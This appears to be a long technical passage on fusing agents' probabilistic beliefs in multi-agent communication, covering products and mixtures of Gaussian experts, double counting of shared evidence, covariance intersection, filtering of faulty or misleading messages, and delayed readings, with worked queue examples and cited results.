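If z has several components and the encoders output a separate variance for each, the formulas apply to each component in turn.

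For a worked example, let z be the length of queue 2, treated as a continuous number.

| | Mean | Variance | Precision | Precision × mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior | 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Expert A | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Expert B | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product | 3.17 | 0.67 | 1.50 | 4.75 |

Expert A supplies two thirds of the total precision, so the combined mean lies closest to A's. The combined variance is smaller than any of the three experts' variances and doesn't depend on their means. If B had agreed exactly with A, the variance would still be 0.67, so disagreement between experts never makes a Gaussian product less certain.

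The quotient version gives the same answer in more steps. A's own belief, including the prior, has a mean of 3.6 and a variance of 0.8, and B's has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2. Their precisions add up to 1.75, and subtracting the precision of the extra prior leaves 1.5.

That subtraction is numerically fragile. In this Gaussian model, a correct belief is never vaguer than the prior, but a neural network can easily output a belief that is. Suppose both encoders output a mean of 3 and a variance of 7.9. The total precision is 2/7.9 − 0.25 = 0.003, and the formula gives a queue length of 82, with a variance of 316, although the queue holds at most five jobs. With variances above 8, the precision is negative and no Gaussian exists. Wu and Goodman prevent this with a squashing function that keeps every variance below N/(N − 1) times the prior variance. (Their supplement prints the inequality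 backwards, but the function enforces the right one.) For a large team, this limit is barely above the prior variance. The preferred version needs no limit because it only adds positive numbers.

### One encoder per agent

A receiver needs a belief no matter which messages arrive. Some earlier multimodal models used a separate encoder for each combination of inputs. N inputs have 2^N combinations, including the empty one, so ten agents would require 1,024 encoders and a hundred would require about 10^30. Multiplying beliefs takes only N encoders, because the receiver can leave out the factor for any missing message. If only A's message arrives, the receiver's belief about queue 2 has a mean of 3.6 and a variance of 0.8. If nothing arrives, its belief is the prior. Messages can arrive in any order, since the receiver keeps only two running sums for each component of z.

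Leaving out a factor when a message is lost treats silence as no evidence. This is right only if the loss doesn't depend on the hidden state. If a robot goes silent because it has driven into a jammed area, its silence is a clue to where it is, but the product leaves out this evidence.

Wu and Goodman compared the MVAE with JMVAE, which has an extra encoder for the combined inputs. The table gives results for MNIST, handwritten digits with their labels, and CelebA, celebrity photos with 18 attributes such as wearing glasses. The log-likelihoods are for unseen image–label pairs, and higher is better.

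| Model | Encoder parameters, MNIST | Log-likelihood, MNIST | Encoder parameters, CelebA | Log-likelihood, CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JMVAE | 2.06 million | −90.8 | 9.05 million | −6242.2 |
| MVAE-Q | 1.06 million | −96.6 | 4.45 million | −6294.9 |
| MVAE | 1.06 million | −90.9 | 4.45 million | −6242.0 |
| MVAE, one encoder per attribute | not tested | not tested | 10.9 million | −6239.9 |

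The MVAE matches JMVAE with about half the parameters, while the quotient version is clearly worse on both datasets. In the last row, every attribute counts as a separate modality, for 19 in all, and JMVAE would need about 3.6 trillion parameters to handle them. A conditional autoencoder, which only generates images from labels, beat the MVAE at that task, scoring −87.8 on MNIST digits given their labels, compared with −88.6 for the MVAE.

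Wu and Goodman also trained the 19-modality model on incomplete data, keeping each modality of each example with a probability of only 0.1. The model predicted attributes nearly as accurately as when trained on complete data.

### Training on random subsets

A model trained only on complete sets of messages can learn experts that are useless on their own, because many different sets of factors have the same product. In the queue example, A could report a mean of 9 and a variance of 4 while B reports a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The sums are the same as before, so the combined belief still has a mean of 3.17 and a variance of 0.67, and the training loss is the same in both cases. But if B's message is lost, the receiver estimates 5.5 jobs in a queue that holds five, when it should estimate 3.6.

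Wu and Goodman therefore train on parts of each example as well. At each step, they add up the ELBO for the full set, the ELBO for every single modality and the ELBO for k randomly chosen subsets:

ELBO(x₁, …, x_N) + Σ ELBO(xᵢ) + Σ ELBO(X_j), with j from 1 to k

With 19 modalities and k = 1, this takes 21 terms instead of more than 500,000. A larger k hardly changed the likelihood but brought the encoders' output closer to the true posterior. A team can get a similar effect by dropping messages at random during training.

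*Disentangling shared and private latent factors in multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Märtens and Yau, 2024) describes a weakness in this scheme. Each term trains the decoders to rebuild only the inputs that the encoders received, so the model is never trained to predict one modality from another. For the schedulers, A's encoder would learn to describe queues 1 and 2, but no term would train it to predict the length of queue 3 from them.

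The sum also isn't a proper bound on the joint likelihood. Wu and Goodman (2019), in *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning*, found this fault in many multimodal autoencoders, and Daunhawer, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *On the Limitations of Multimodal VAEs*, confirmed that it affects the MVAE's sub-sampled training. Wu and Goodman's replacement covers two modalities, x and y. It bounds log p(x) + log p(y ∣ x) + log p(y) + log p(x ∣ y), which is exactly twice the joint log-likelihood. The conditional terms penalize the KL divergence from the belief based on one modality to the belief based on both, so each encoder has to account for what the other might add.

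A team largely avoids the first problem if its decoder predicts the true state. This is because every subset of messages then has the same target, which includes the queues that the senders didn't see.

### Weights on the experts

The plain product treats every reported variance as correct. In *Generalized Product of Experts for Automatic and Principled Fusion of Gaussian Process Predictions*, Cao and Fleet (2014) correct for this by raising each expert's density to a non-negative power αᵢ. For a Gaussian, this multiplies the precision by αᵢ and leaves the mean unchanged. Setting αᵢ to 0 removes that expert, and setting every αᵢ to 1 gives the plain product.

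With a weight of 0.8 on expert A, 0.2 on expert B and full weight on the prior, the total precision in the queue example is

0.25 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 1.10,

and the mean is (0.5 + 3.2 + 0.05) / 1.10 = 3.41, with a variance of 0.91. The mean has moved towards A although A's weight fell, because B lost much more of its influence. The variance has risen from 0.67 because the weights discount the evidence as a whole.

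These weights sum to one, so the experts' contribution Σ αᵢTᵢ is an average of their precisions. It can't exceed the precision of the best expert, however many there are. In a plain product, by contrast, precision grows with every message. If every expert has a variance of 1 and the prior has a variance of 4, the combined variances are:

| Number of experts | Plain product | Equal weights summing to one |
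| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.80 |

The correct column depends on whether each expert adds new evidence. If ten messages repeat one reading, the variance should stay at 0.80. If they report ten independent readings, the variance should fall to 0.098, and the weighted product overstates it about eightfold.

Deisenroth and Ng (2015), in *Distributed Gaussian Processes*, saw both errors in practice. A Gaussian process is a regression method that gives each prediction a mean and a variance, and they split a dataset among many such models to save computation. The plain product grew overconfident as they added experts, especially in regions without data, and the version with weights summing to one overstated the variance where data were plentiful. Their rule allows any weights. When each expert's belief includes the prior, it divides by the prior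 raised to the power Σβᵢ − 1, where βᵢ are the weights, so nothing is divided out if the weights sum to one. If every weight is 1, the rule gives the quotient that Volker Tresp used in 2000 and that Wu and Goodman later derived for the MVAE.

Cao and Fleet base each expert's weight on the drop in entropy from the prior to the expert's belief, so an expert that has learned nothing gets a weight of zero. For a Gaussian, the drop is half the log of the prior variance divided by the expert's variance. In the queue example, this is ½ ln(4/0.8) = 0.80 for A and ½ ln(4/2) = 0.35 for B, which become 0.70 and 0.30 after rescaling to sum to one.

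Tests of the rule used 512 Gaussian-process experts, each trained on 256 points. The table shows results for the SARCOS dataset with randomly chosen training points. Both scores are standardized, and lower is better.

| Rule | Squared error | Negative log probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain product | 0.438 | 205.27 |
| Mixture (weighted sum) | 0.164 | −0.53 |
| Weighted product | 0.060 | −1.45 |

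The plain product has a very poor second score because, like an overconfident model, it puts almost no probability on the correct value. Equal weights would help with that, but Deisenroth and Ng note that they would leave the means unchanged. The fall in squared error from 0.438 to 0.060 must therefore come from giving different experts different weights. The mixture used the same weights as the weighted product, so comparing the two is a fair test of adding against multiplying. Cao and Fleet caution that a large drop in entropy doesn't guarantee a reliable expert, since a badly specified model can be confidently wrong.

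*Transductive Log Opinion Pool of Gaussian Process Experts* (2015) gave a theoretical basis to the weighted product, which at first had looked like a heuristic. The paper treats the product as a logarithmic opinion pool, a known way to merge experts' forecasts. When the weights sum to one, the pool is the distribution q that minimizes the weighted average of KL(q ‖ qᵢ) over the experts qᵢ. This divergence is large if q puts probability where an expert puts almost none, so the pool concentrates on values that are plausible under every expert.

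### The case for adding instead

A mixture of experts adds the densities. With equal weights, q(z) = (1/N) · Σ qᵢ(z), which amounts to picking one expert at random and using its belief. The rules give quite different results for the same two schedulers. In the last two rows, each scheduler's own belief includes the prior.

| Rule | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product with one prior | 3.17 | 0.67 |
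| Weighted product, 0.8 and 0.2 | 3.41 | 0.91 |
| Weighted product, 0.5 and 0.5 | 3.00 | 1.14 |
| Mixture, 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| Plain average of the means | 2.55 | none |

Averaging the means, much as CommNet averages its vectors, ignores A's greater precision and gives no variance. The mixture has the same mean, but its variance also reflects the disagreement, since the distance between the two means adds 1.10 to it. Unlike a product of Gaussians, the mixture can have two peaks.

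*Variational Mixture-of-Experts Autoencoders for Multi-Modal Deep Generative Models* (Shi, Siddharth and colleagues, 2019) argues for mixtures because if one expert in a product assigns a value almost no probability, so does the product, whatever the other experts assign. This does little harm when the experts' variances are right, but Shi and colleagues expect training to get them wrong, because some modalities are harder to learn than others and the networks start from different random parameters.

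For instance, B might report an old reading of 1 with a variance of 0.04 when queue 2 holds four jobs. The product then has a mean of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so it gives almost no probability to the true length. A mixture would still put half of its probability on A's belief, which is close to the true length. Shi and colleagues built a mixture model, the MMVAE, and trained it on pairs of images that show the same digit in different styles. The pairs it generated matched more often than the MVAE's.

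But a mixture can't accumulate evidence. If two experts have the same mean and each have a variance of 1, their mixture also has a variance of 1, even if their readings were independent.

Daunhawer and colleagues prove that this limits training too. A mixture-based model has to reconstruct every modality from a z that came from only some of them. Its ELBO therefore falls short of the true log-likelihood by at least

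Δ = Σ ω_A · H(X_rest ∣ X_A),

where ω_A is the weight of subset A in the mixture and H(X_rest ∣ X_A) is the uncertainty about the other modalities that remains after seeing that subset. No amount of training removes this gap. If two agents each see a different fair coin, Δ is 1 bit out of a total of 2. If both see the same coin, it is zero. Agents with partial views are closer to the first case, because each knows things the others don't. The theorem doesn't show that a product will do better, as Daunhawer and colleagues acknowledge. It only removes this particular obstacle, and the product can still fit badly for other reasons.

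### Do products or mixtures work better?

Shi and colleagues had concluded that products seemed unsuited to multimodal learning. Kutuzova, Krause and colleagues (2021) replied in *Multimodal Variational Autoencoders for Semi-Supervised Learning: In Defense of Product-of-Experts* that a product works like a logical AND, so it should help when each input holds part of the answer. To test this, they cut images of digits in half, treated the top and bottom as two modalities, and had a separate classifier identify the reconstructed digits.

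| Model | Accuracy from both halves | From the top half | From the bottom half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMVAE (mixture) | 0.539 | 0.221 | 0.283 |
| SVAE (product) | 0.948 | 0.872 | 0.816 |
| VAEVAE | 0.956 | 0.887 | 0.830 |

The combination rule can't explain all of this very large gap, because the mixture also failed when it was given a single half and had nothing to combine. Kutuzova and colleagues class VAEVAE as a product model, but the version they tested has a separate network that takes both halves as input, so SVAE is better evidence for multiplication. SVAE still differs from the MVAE, because it adds networks that stand in for a missing modality. They left the MVAE out because it had done badly in earlier comparisons.

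They also repeated Shi and colleagues' test with matching digits, where either image alone is enough to identify the digit. In that test, the mixture was best at generating one image from the other. The split digits are a closer match to a team of agents with separate views.

Experiments by Märtens and Yau suggest that the MVAE's weakness comes partly from its training. They compared the MVAE with the MMVAE and with MoPoE, which multiplies the experts within each subset of modalities and then mixes the results. Both were consistently better than the MVAE at predicting one modality from another. MoPoE also multiplies beliefs, but its training objective includes cross-modal predictions, which the MVAE's does not.

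More recent papers propose rules between the two extremes. *Aggregation of Dependent Expert Distributions in Multimodal Variational Autoencoders* (Mancisidor, Jenssen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the Gaussian product but allows the experts' errors to be correlated. On a dataset that combines two kinds of digit images with text, 38% of the MVAE's outputs matched the input they came from, compared with 72% for the MMVAE and 82% for the new model. However, the MVAE produced the most realistic images. Its score on a standard measure of distance from real images was 41, compared with 79 for the new model and 154 for the MMVAE.

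Vo and Valera (2026), in *Hellinger Multimodal Variational Autoencoders*, add the square roots of the densities and square the sum:

q(z) ∝ (Σ λᵢ √qᵢ(z))², with weights λᵢ that sum to one

Expanding the square gives each expert's own density, as in a mixture, plus terms of the form √(qᵢqⱼ), which are large only where two experts overlap. For the two schedulers' beliefs with equal weights, the result has a mean of 2.73 and a variance of 2.02, between the mixture and the weighted product. Vo and Valera tested the rule on simulated experts. The accurate experts were centred on 0, and two wrong but more precise experts were centred on 4. The plain product did poorly. Even with five accurate experts, its mean would be 2, because the five together are only as precise as the two wrong experts together. As the number of accurate experts grew, the new rule's result overlapped the true distribution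 more than the mixture did. However, the rule can't pool independent evidence as a product does, because it returns identical experts' shared distribution unchanged.

The most relevant of their tests for a team of agents measures how well a linear classifier can predict facial attributes from z, since an agent's policy also has to extract useful facts from the combined belief. The scores are mean average precision on CelebA, and higher is better.

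| Model | Image only | Text only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MVAE (product) | 0.326 | 0.327 | 0.349 |
| MMVAE (mixture) | 0.360 | 0.410 | 0.369 |
| MoPoE (mixture of products) | 0.362 | 0.398 | 0.398 |
| HELVAE (Vo and Valera's rule) | 0.365 | 0.400 | 0.408 |

The MVAE has the lowest score with both inputs, but it gains the most from the second input. The mixture does worse with both than with text alone, as one would expect if it sometimes draws z from the less informative image. The MVAE's low score is mainly due to its individual experts, which are weak even before they are multiplied.

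## When agents share the same evidence or the same mistakes

Multiplying agents' beliefs gives the right answer only if each belief includes evidence that the others lack. When the same piece of evidence arrives through several agents, multiplying treats it as several independent pieces. This double counting makes the combined belief too precise, and nothing in the result shows the error.

### A shared prior that grows with every exchange

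When the two schedulers in the earlier example multiplied beliefs that both contained a 20% prior, they counted that prior twice. A team that exchanges beliefs repeatedly makes this error every round, because the combined belief from one round becomes the shared prior for the next. Suppose three schedulers agree that queue 2 holds about two jobs, with a variance of 4 and therefore a precision of 0.25. They get no new readings but keep multiplying their beliefs. The precision rises to 0.75 after one round, 2.25 after two and 60.75 after five, by which point the standard deviation has fallen from 2 jobs to 0.13 without any new evidence.

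Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, analyse this error in teams of robots that build a shared model of their surroundings. If the shared belief has precision T and robot i's new data add ΔTᵢ, multiplying the beliefs of n robots gives a precision of

nT + Σ ΔTᵢ, although the correct value is T + Σ ΔTᵢ.

Precision times mean follows the same pattern. The two exact corrections are those Wu and Goodman used for a fixed prior. The receiver can divide the product by n − 1 copies of the shared belief. Alternatively, each robot can send only its evidence increment, which is what its new data add, and the receiver adds the increments to its own copy of the shared belief.

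Dividing out the shared belief and sending increments give the same result if every message arrives, but only increments tolerate losses. Suppose three schedulers share a belief with a precision of 1, and each gets a reading with a precision of 3. Scheduler A receives the messages from B and C, so its precision rises to 10, but B and C receive nothing and stay at 4. Each scheduler then gets another reading, with a precision of 0.5, and A again hears from both. If A divides out two copies of its earlier belief, wrongly assuming that B and C share it, its precision becomes 10.5 + 4.5 + 4.5 − 20 = −0.5, which is impossible because a Gaussian's precision must be positive. If B and C send increments instead, A adds three times 0.5 to 10 and correctly gets 11.5.

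Wu and colleagues prove that adding any subset of the increments gives the correct belief for the data behind that subset. If a message is lost, the team therefore loses only the evidence in that message. A message that arrives twice would be counted twice, so each robot has to record which increments it has already added.

Such records are harder to keep when agents pass on what they have heard. In *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013) give the example of a customer who posts a poor restaurant rating. A second customer, influenced by it, does the same. The first customer takes this as confirmation and posts another poor rating. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy show that removing the repeated evidence exactly is possible only if the graph of who heard from whom, and when, meets certain conditions. Their algorithm also needs an administrator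 who knows that graph.

### What double counting costs

In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, three robots map a quantity that varies over a square area. They have a limited travel budget and prefer to go where the shared belief is most uncertain. Under coordinated planning, each robot also accounts for the readings its teammates are about to collect. The table gives the map's final root-mean-square error, averaged over 100 runs.

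| Combination rule | Simulated field, separate planning | Simulated field, coordinated planning | Real temperatures, separate planning | Real temperatures, coordinated planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product of beliefs | 0.727 | 0.564 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| Evidence increments | 0.330 | 0.129 | 0.589 | 0.354 |

The product does badly because it at least triples the precision in every round. The robots soon become almost certain of their beliefs, expect to learn nothing more, and stop exploring.

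Double counting did much less damage in a second task, where three rovers decide which rocks to sample. A good rock earns 10 points and a bad one loses 10. When the rovers started with the correct prior, an even chance that each rock was good, they averaged 31.4 points under both rules, although their beliefs under the product rule were far from correct. An even prior stays even however often the rovers multiply it. Counting later evidence too often makes a belief too extreme, but probably rarely moves it to the wrong side of 50%.

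When the prior was wrong, the repair raised the reward from 26.5 to 30.9 and the accuracy of the beliefs from 0.72 to 0.95. The rovers in this test began with a probability of about 18% that a rock was good. If they have no readings, multiplying three copies of that belief lowers the probability to about 1%, and doing so again lowers it to about one in 700,000, which is too low for a few good readings to correct.

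In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) produced two extreme forms of the same error. Their agents look for an object by moving between the nodes of a graph, and a sensor indicates with 80% reliability whether the object is at their current location. In the first simulation, two agents started with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. They could not move to collect more evidence, but they became more and more confident by exchanging beliefs. Çatal and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

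In the second simulation, four agents started strongly convinced that the object was at location 1. All of them eventually went there and didn't see it, yet none could rule the location out. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt, because the beliefs an agent receives outweigh what it has seen itself. Failing to see the object once divides an agent's odds that it is there by four. But if the agent's three teammates each send odds of 99 to 1 in favour of location 1, multiplying by those odds raises the agent's own by a factor of almost a million.

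Both effects disappeared when Çatal and colleagues repeated the simulations with likelihood sharing, in which an agent sends only the probability of its latest observation given each possible location of the object. This message is an evidence increment for one observation.

However, over all combinations of starting points and object locations, two agents found the object about equally often whether they shared likelihoods or beliefs, and more often than agents that didn't communicate. As with the rovers, double counting probably had little to amplify. Agents in this task typically start with equal probabilities over the possible locations, whereas the two simulations started from deliberately misleading beliefs.

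### Agreement through repetition

Repeated messages can also mislead a team that averages beliefs instead of multiplying them. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues (2026) placed four agents at the corners of a 50 × 50 grid with a hidden target. Each agent saw only two cells in every direction and headed for the cell it considered most likely to contain the target. The table shows the results when at least two agents had to reach the target within 200 steps and the network neither lost nor delayed messages.

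| What agents send | Success rate | Herding rate | Messages per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.404 | not reported | 0 |
| The most likely cell, at every step | 0.388 | 0.963 | 1,856 |
| The five most likely cells and their probabilities, at every step | 0.639 | 0.990 | 1,537 |
| The same, but only after a large enough change in belief | 0.734 | 0.062 | 19 |

In the last two rows, the receiver takes a weighted average of its own probabilities and the senders', giving more weight to confident senders. Up to half of its new belief can come from teammates at each step, so after five steps its original belief may account for as little as 3%. A wrong guess by one confident agent can then spread to the whole team and return to that agent as apparent support. In the last row, an agent sends a message only when the entropy of its belief, a measure of uncertainty, has changed by at least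 0.20 nats since its previous message.

Farr and colleagues count a run as herding if the team fails while its members' beliefs are nearly the same. The herding rates must be shares of the failed runs, since 64% of the runs in the third row succeeded. A failed run can count as herding even if the agents weren't confident about a wrong cell, because agents that had all learned next to nothing would also have similar beliefs.

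Less herding does not always mean more success. When three agents had to reach the target, sending messages only after changes of at least 0.05 nats cut the number of messages per run from 1,605 to 51 and the herding rate from 1.00 to 0.63, while the success rate went from 0.629 to 0.615. The success rate was highest, at 0.755, with a threshold of 0.35 nats, even though herding was twice as common as with a threshold of 0.20 nats.

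A different average avoids counting the prior repeatedly and can still add up evidence. Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed (2023), in *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing*, study K agents that exchange beliefs only with their neighbours in a network. Each agent multiplies its prior b(s) by the likelihood of its own observation raised to a power β. It then takes a geometric average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs, with weights that sum to one. If all agents are connected, all weights are 1/K and β = K, the result is

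Π [p(oₖ ∣ s)^K · b(s)]^(1/K) = b(s) · Π p(oₖ ∣ s), before rescaling.

The prior and each observation count once, so every agent has the belief that a central computer would calculate from all the observations. In sparser networks, Kayaalp and colleagues prove a limit on how far each agent's belief can be from the central one. The limit is tighter when the network is better connected and when the influence of the environment's past states fades quickly. If messages fail, an agent that receives none wrongly counts its own observation K times. The proof also assumes that observations are independent given the state, so it does not cover errors that the agents share.

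*Diffusion as Prior Construction*, a proposal from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, changes the order of these steps. The agent first combines the beliefs it has received into a prior, using a convex approximation in place of their product, and then applies its own observation with Bayes' rule. Because the agent's observation comes last, messages can't dilute it in that step. In both static and changing environments, the method made agents' beliefs agree more closely without making them less accurate. This greater consensus doesn't necessarily mean the agents will succeed, since the grid search shows that agents can also agree when they fail.

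### When the errors are correlated

Sending evidence increments doesn't help if the evidence contains a common error. Two schedulers may read the same faulty counter, or run identical copies of a network that misreads the same pattern. The problem is that their errors occur together, not that their reports are similar, since accurate reports on the same queue would be similar too.

If two unbiased readings each have an error variance of 1 and the correlation between their errors is 0.8, the average of the two has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.9. A product of experts gives the same mean but puts the variance at 0.5. For n such readings, the true variance of the average is 0.8 + 0.2/n, which never falls below 0.8.

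| Number of readings | True variance of the average | Variance from the product | Variance from covariance intersection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1 |

Covariance intersection, in the last column, is a standard way to combine estimates when their correlation is unknown. For estimates A and B with precisions T_A and T_B, Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, gives the combined precision as

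T = ωT_A + (1 − ω)T_B,

with ω between 0 and 1. If an estimate has several components, T_A and T_B are matrices, and the receiver picks the ω that makes, for example, the sum of the combined variances as small as possible. For Gaussians this is the weighted product of experts with weights that sum to one, but here the weights come with a guarantee. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, the result stays consistent whatever the true correlation is. The stated variance is never smaller than the true one, provided that this also holds for the two original estimates.

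In principle, a team could keep track of the correlations and correct for them exactly, but this requires either a central computer or reliable links between all agents, as Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025) note in *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*. They prove that covariance intersection is the best way to combine two estimates among all unbiased linear rules that are guaranteed never to understate the error of the result. The proof holds even when each estimate covers only part of the state, as with schedulers that see different queues. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, reports that covariance intersection is not necessarily the best rule for three or more estimates.

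The drawback of this guarantee is that covariance intersection treats all the data as totally correlated and can't exploit independent information (*State Estimation*, 2026). Suppose scheduler A knows the length of queue 1 with a variance of 1 and that of queue 2 with a variance of 10, while scheduler B has the opposite variances. With ω = 0.5, covariance intersection gives both lengths a variance of 1.82. Neither scheduler alone could estimate both queues nearly this well, but if their errors are independent, the product's variance of 0.91 is correct and covariance intersection's is twice as large as it should be.

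The loss can be negligible in practice. In Wu and colleagues' mapping test with coordinated planning, covariance intersection had an error of 0.134 on the simulated field, compared with 0.129 for exact increments. On the real temperatures, the errors were 0.343 and 0.354, respectively. Both differences are within the noise. Wu and colleagues explain that on the simulated field, covariance intersection inflated the variance but did not change the mean, on which the map depends.

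Designers who know that part of each error is independent can use a less cautious version of the rule. *Optimality of Split Covariance Intersection Fusion* (2023) examines its optimal form. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, suppose each agent's variance of 1 consists of 0.8 that the agents may share and 0.2 that is independent. This version divides only the 0.8 by the agent's weight. With equal weights, each agent's variance becomes 0.8/0.5 + 0.2 = 1.8, and multiplying the two Gaussians gives a variance of 0.9, which is the true value.

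### A confident sender that is wrong

None of these rules protects a team from a sender that is badly wrong but reports a tiny variance. The earlier example of a precise but outdated reading showed this for the product, and covariance intersection can do worse. Suppose five agents correctly report that a queue holds four jobs, each with a variance of 1, and a sixth has a broken sensor and reports an empty queue with a variance of 0.01. The product has a mean of 0.19 jobs. If covariance intersection minimizes the variance of this one number, it gives the broken sensor all the weight and estimates that the queue is empty.

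A receiver can try to detect such a sender by checking whether its message fits the others. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, built an early system that does this for messages from variational encoders. Each agent sends the means and standard deviations of a latent vector that describes its surroundings. A Gaussian process, trained together with the encoder, models how strongly two agents' vectors should be related, given the agents' relative positions.

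The receiver then compares explanations for the whole set of messages. Each sender may be truthful, describing a plausible scene unrelated to its surroundings, or sending something that no real scene would produce. The receiver uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each sender is truthful, then multiplies that sender's contribution by this probability.

In one test, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and together had to decide whether it showed an airplane or a car. The table gives their accuracy with at most one bad sender. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

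| Bad sender | Accuracy without filtering | Accuracy with filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.750 | 0.762 |
| Faulty, with no aim | 0.742 | 0.746 |
| Trained to mislead, unaware of any filter | 0.502 | 0.752 |
| Trained to mislead with messages in the normal range | 0.549 | 0.735 |

A sender trained against this filter still lowered the accuracy to 0.635. In a second task, where agents had to cover a grid quickly, one self-interested agent sending misleading messages reduced the team's coverage after 58 steps from 72% to 45%, about the same as without communication. Filtering raised coverage to 65%.

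Filtering thus works well against deliberate deception, but agents with a common reward have no reason to deceive each other. They can still send faulty messages, but in the faulty-sender row these did little harm even without a filter. One reason may be that Mitchell and colleagues add the messages together instead of multiplying densities, so a tiny reported variance doesn't increase a sender's influence. They also check only crudely for implausible variances. A receiver that multiplies beliefs could weight each expert's precision by its probability of truthfulness, but their experiments don't test this.

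Comparing messages is also difficult when agents see different things, because an agent that disagrees with all the others may be faulty or may be the only one in a position to see the problem. In the coverage task, replacing the sum of messages with their median, which ignores extremes, cut an honest team's coverage to 51%. If several agents make the same mistake, they can outvote the one that is right, so a correlated error can defeat the filter as well as the product.

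### Which of these problems affect learned encoders

Wu and colleagues give exact repairs only for belief families with simple update formulas, and only when sensor noise is independent. This excludes beliefs produced by neural networks, but their reasoning still helps predict where a learned system will go wrong.

An encoder that sees only the current observation, and trains against a fixed prior that the receiver multiplies in once, avoids counting that prior repeatedly. Each message in effect carries only new evidence. This is no longer true when the encoder has a memory that has absorbed earlier messages. Suppose scheduler A takes one reading with a precision of 1 and sends it to B, which stores it in memory. If the two then exchange their full beliefs and multiply them at every step, the precision doubles each time and reaches 1,024 after ten exchanges, even though there was only one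 reading.

A designer can prevent this by giving each agent two memories. The first holds only the agent's own observations, and the agent uses it to write messages. The second also holds teammates' messages and is used only to choose actions. Each new message already includes the sender's earlier readings, so the receiver must replace that teammate's previous message with the new one instead of multiplying both into its belief.

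Training can hide correlated errors without removing them. If the decoder has to predict the true state from the combined belief, the encoders will learn to report larger variances until the variance of the product is about right. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, two encoders that each report a variance of 1.8 produce the correct 0.9. But if one message is lost, the receiver's variance is 1.8 when it should be 1. In a team of ten, the product would have a variance of 0.18 when the true variance is 0.82. The correction works only for the number of messages usual in training. Randomly dropping messages during training would produce a compromise between different numbers of messages.

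Training on reward can have a similar effect at a later stage, because the policy network may learn that a stated variance of 0.5 usually means an actual variance of 0.9. That could make overconfidence harmless for a fixed team, as it was for the rovers with the correct prior. But this training can't correct a mean that the product has already shifted towards a bad message.

Wrong but confident messages are a particular risk with learned encoders, because the network computes its own variance and may report a small one for an observation unlike any in its training data. A lower limit on the variance restricts how much influence such a message can have. If working agents report a variance of 1 and the limit is 0.25, a faulty sender can have at most four times the weight of any one of them.

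Testing each encoder separately would miss shared errors, because two reports can each have an accurate variance and still have correlated errors. A better test compares the combined variance with the actual squared error as the number of messages increases. If the stated variance keeps falling while the error levels off, the agents are counting the same evidence or the same mistake more than once.

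## Noisy and delayed observations

A variance that was right when a sensor took a reading becomes too small as the reading ages, because the hidden state keeps changing. Papers on communication often group such outdated observations, which describe an earlier state, with problems that need different solutions. These are sensor noise (random error in a current reading), late messages (which arrive after the step in which they were sent), and lost messages.

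| Fault | What a teammate's message can repair | What it can't repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor noise | It can add an independent reading, which reduces the error | An error that both sensors share |
| Outdated observation | It can supply a newer reading | Changes since the newest reading that anyone has |
| Late message | It can still describe things that change slowly | A decision that the receiver has already made |
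| Lost message | A second copy or a later message can replace it | The gap, if all copies disappear |

In *AgentComm-Bench*, Bansal and Gangwani (2026) tested several of these faults separately. In one task, four agents on a 20 × 20 grid each had to visit three points that only a coordinator knew. They reached 96.7% of the points with a perfect channel, 65.8% when every message was 10 to 15 steps late, 10.0% when the channel lost 80% of messages, and 3.6% without messages. When the channel lost 40% of messages at random, sending each message twice raised the share of points reached from 55.0% to 86.1%. When losses came in bursts, the share rose only from 58.3% to 68.3%, because both copies tend to be lost together.

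In another task, the agents pooled their detections of objects by taking the maximum at each location. Lost messages didn't lower the detection score, but outdated ones cut it from 95.8 to 14.0 because objects that had moved on still appeared on the map. Agents that ignored all messages still scored 95.8. All of these agents follow hand-written rules, so the tests don't show how well trained agents could adapt.

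### How much weight an old reading deserves

Suppose the length of queue 2 drifts at random with a variance of 1 per step, and the sensor's error has a variance of 0.5. The variances of independent errors add, so a reading that is k steps old estimates the current length with a variance of 0.5 + k. After three steps the variance is 3.5 and the precision is 0.29. An encoder that doesn't account for the delay still outputs a variance of 0.5, or a precision of 2, so the reading gets seven times its proper weight.

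Now suppose scheduler A sends this reading to B, which has a current reading from an equally good sensor. With a very vague prior, the results are:

| What B does with A's reading | Weight on A's reading | Variance B states | True variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Treats it as current | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Allows for its age | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

If B treats the old reading as current, the error variance of its estimate is double what it would be without the message. Even if B gives the old reading the right weight, the reading improves the estimate only slightly.

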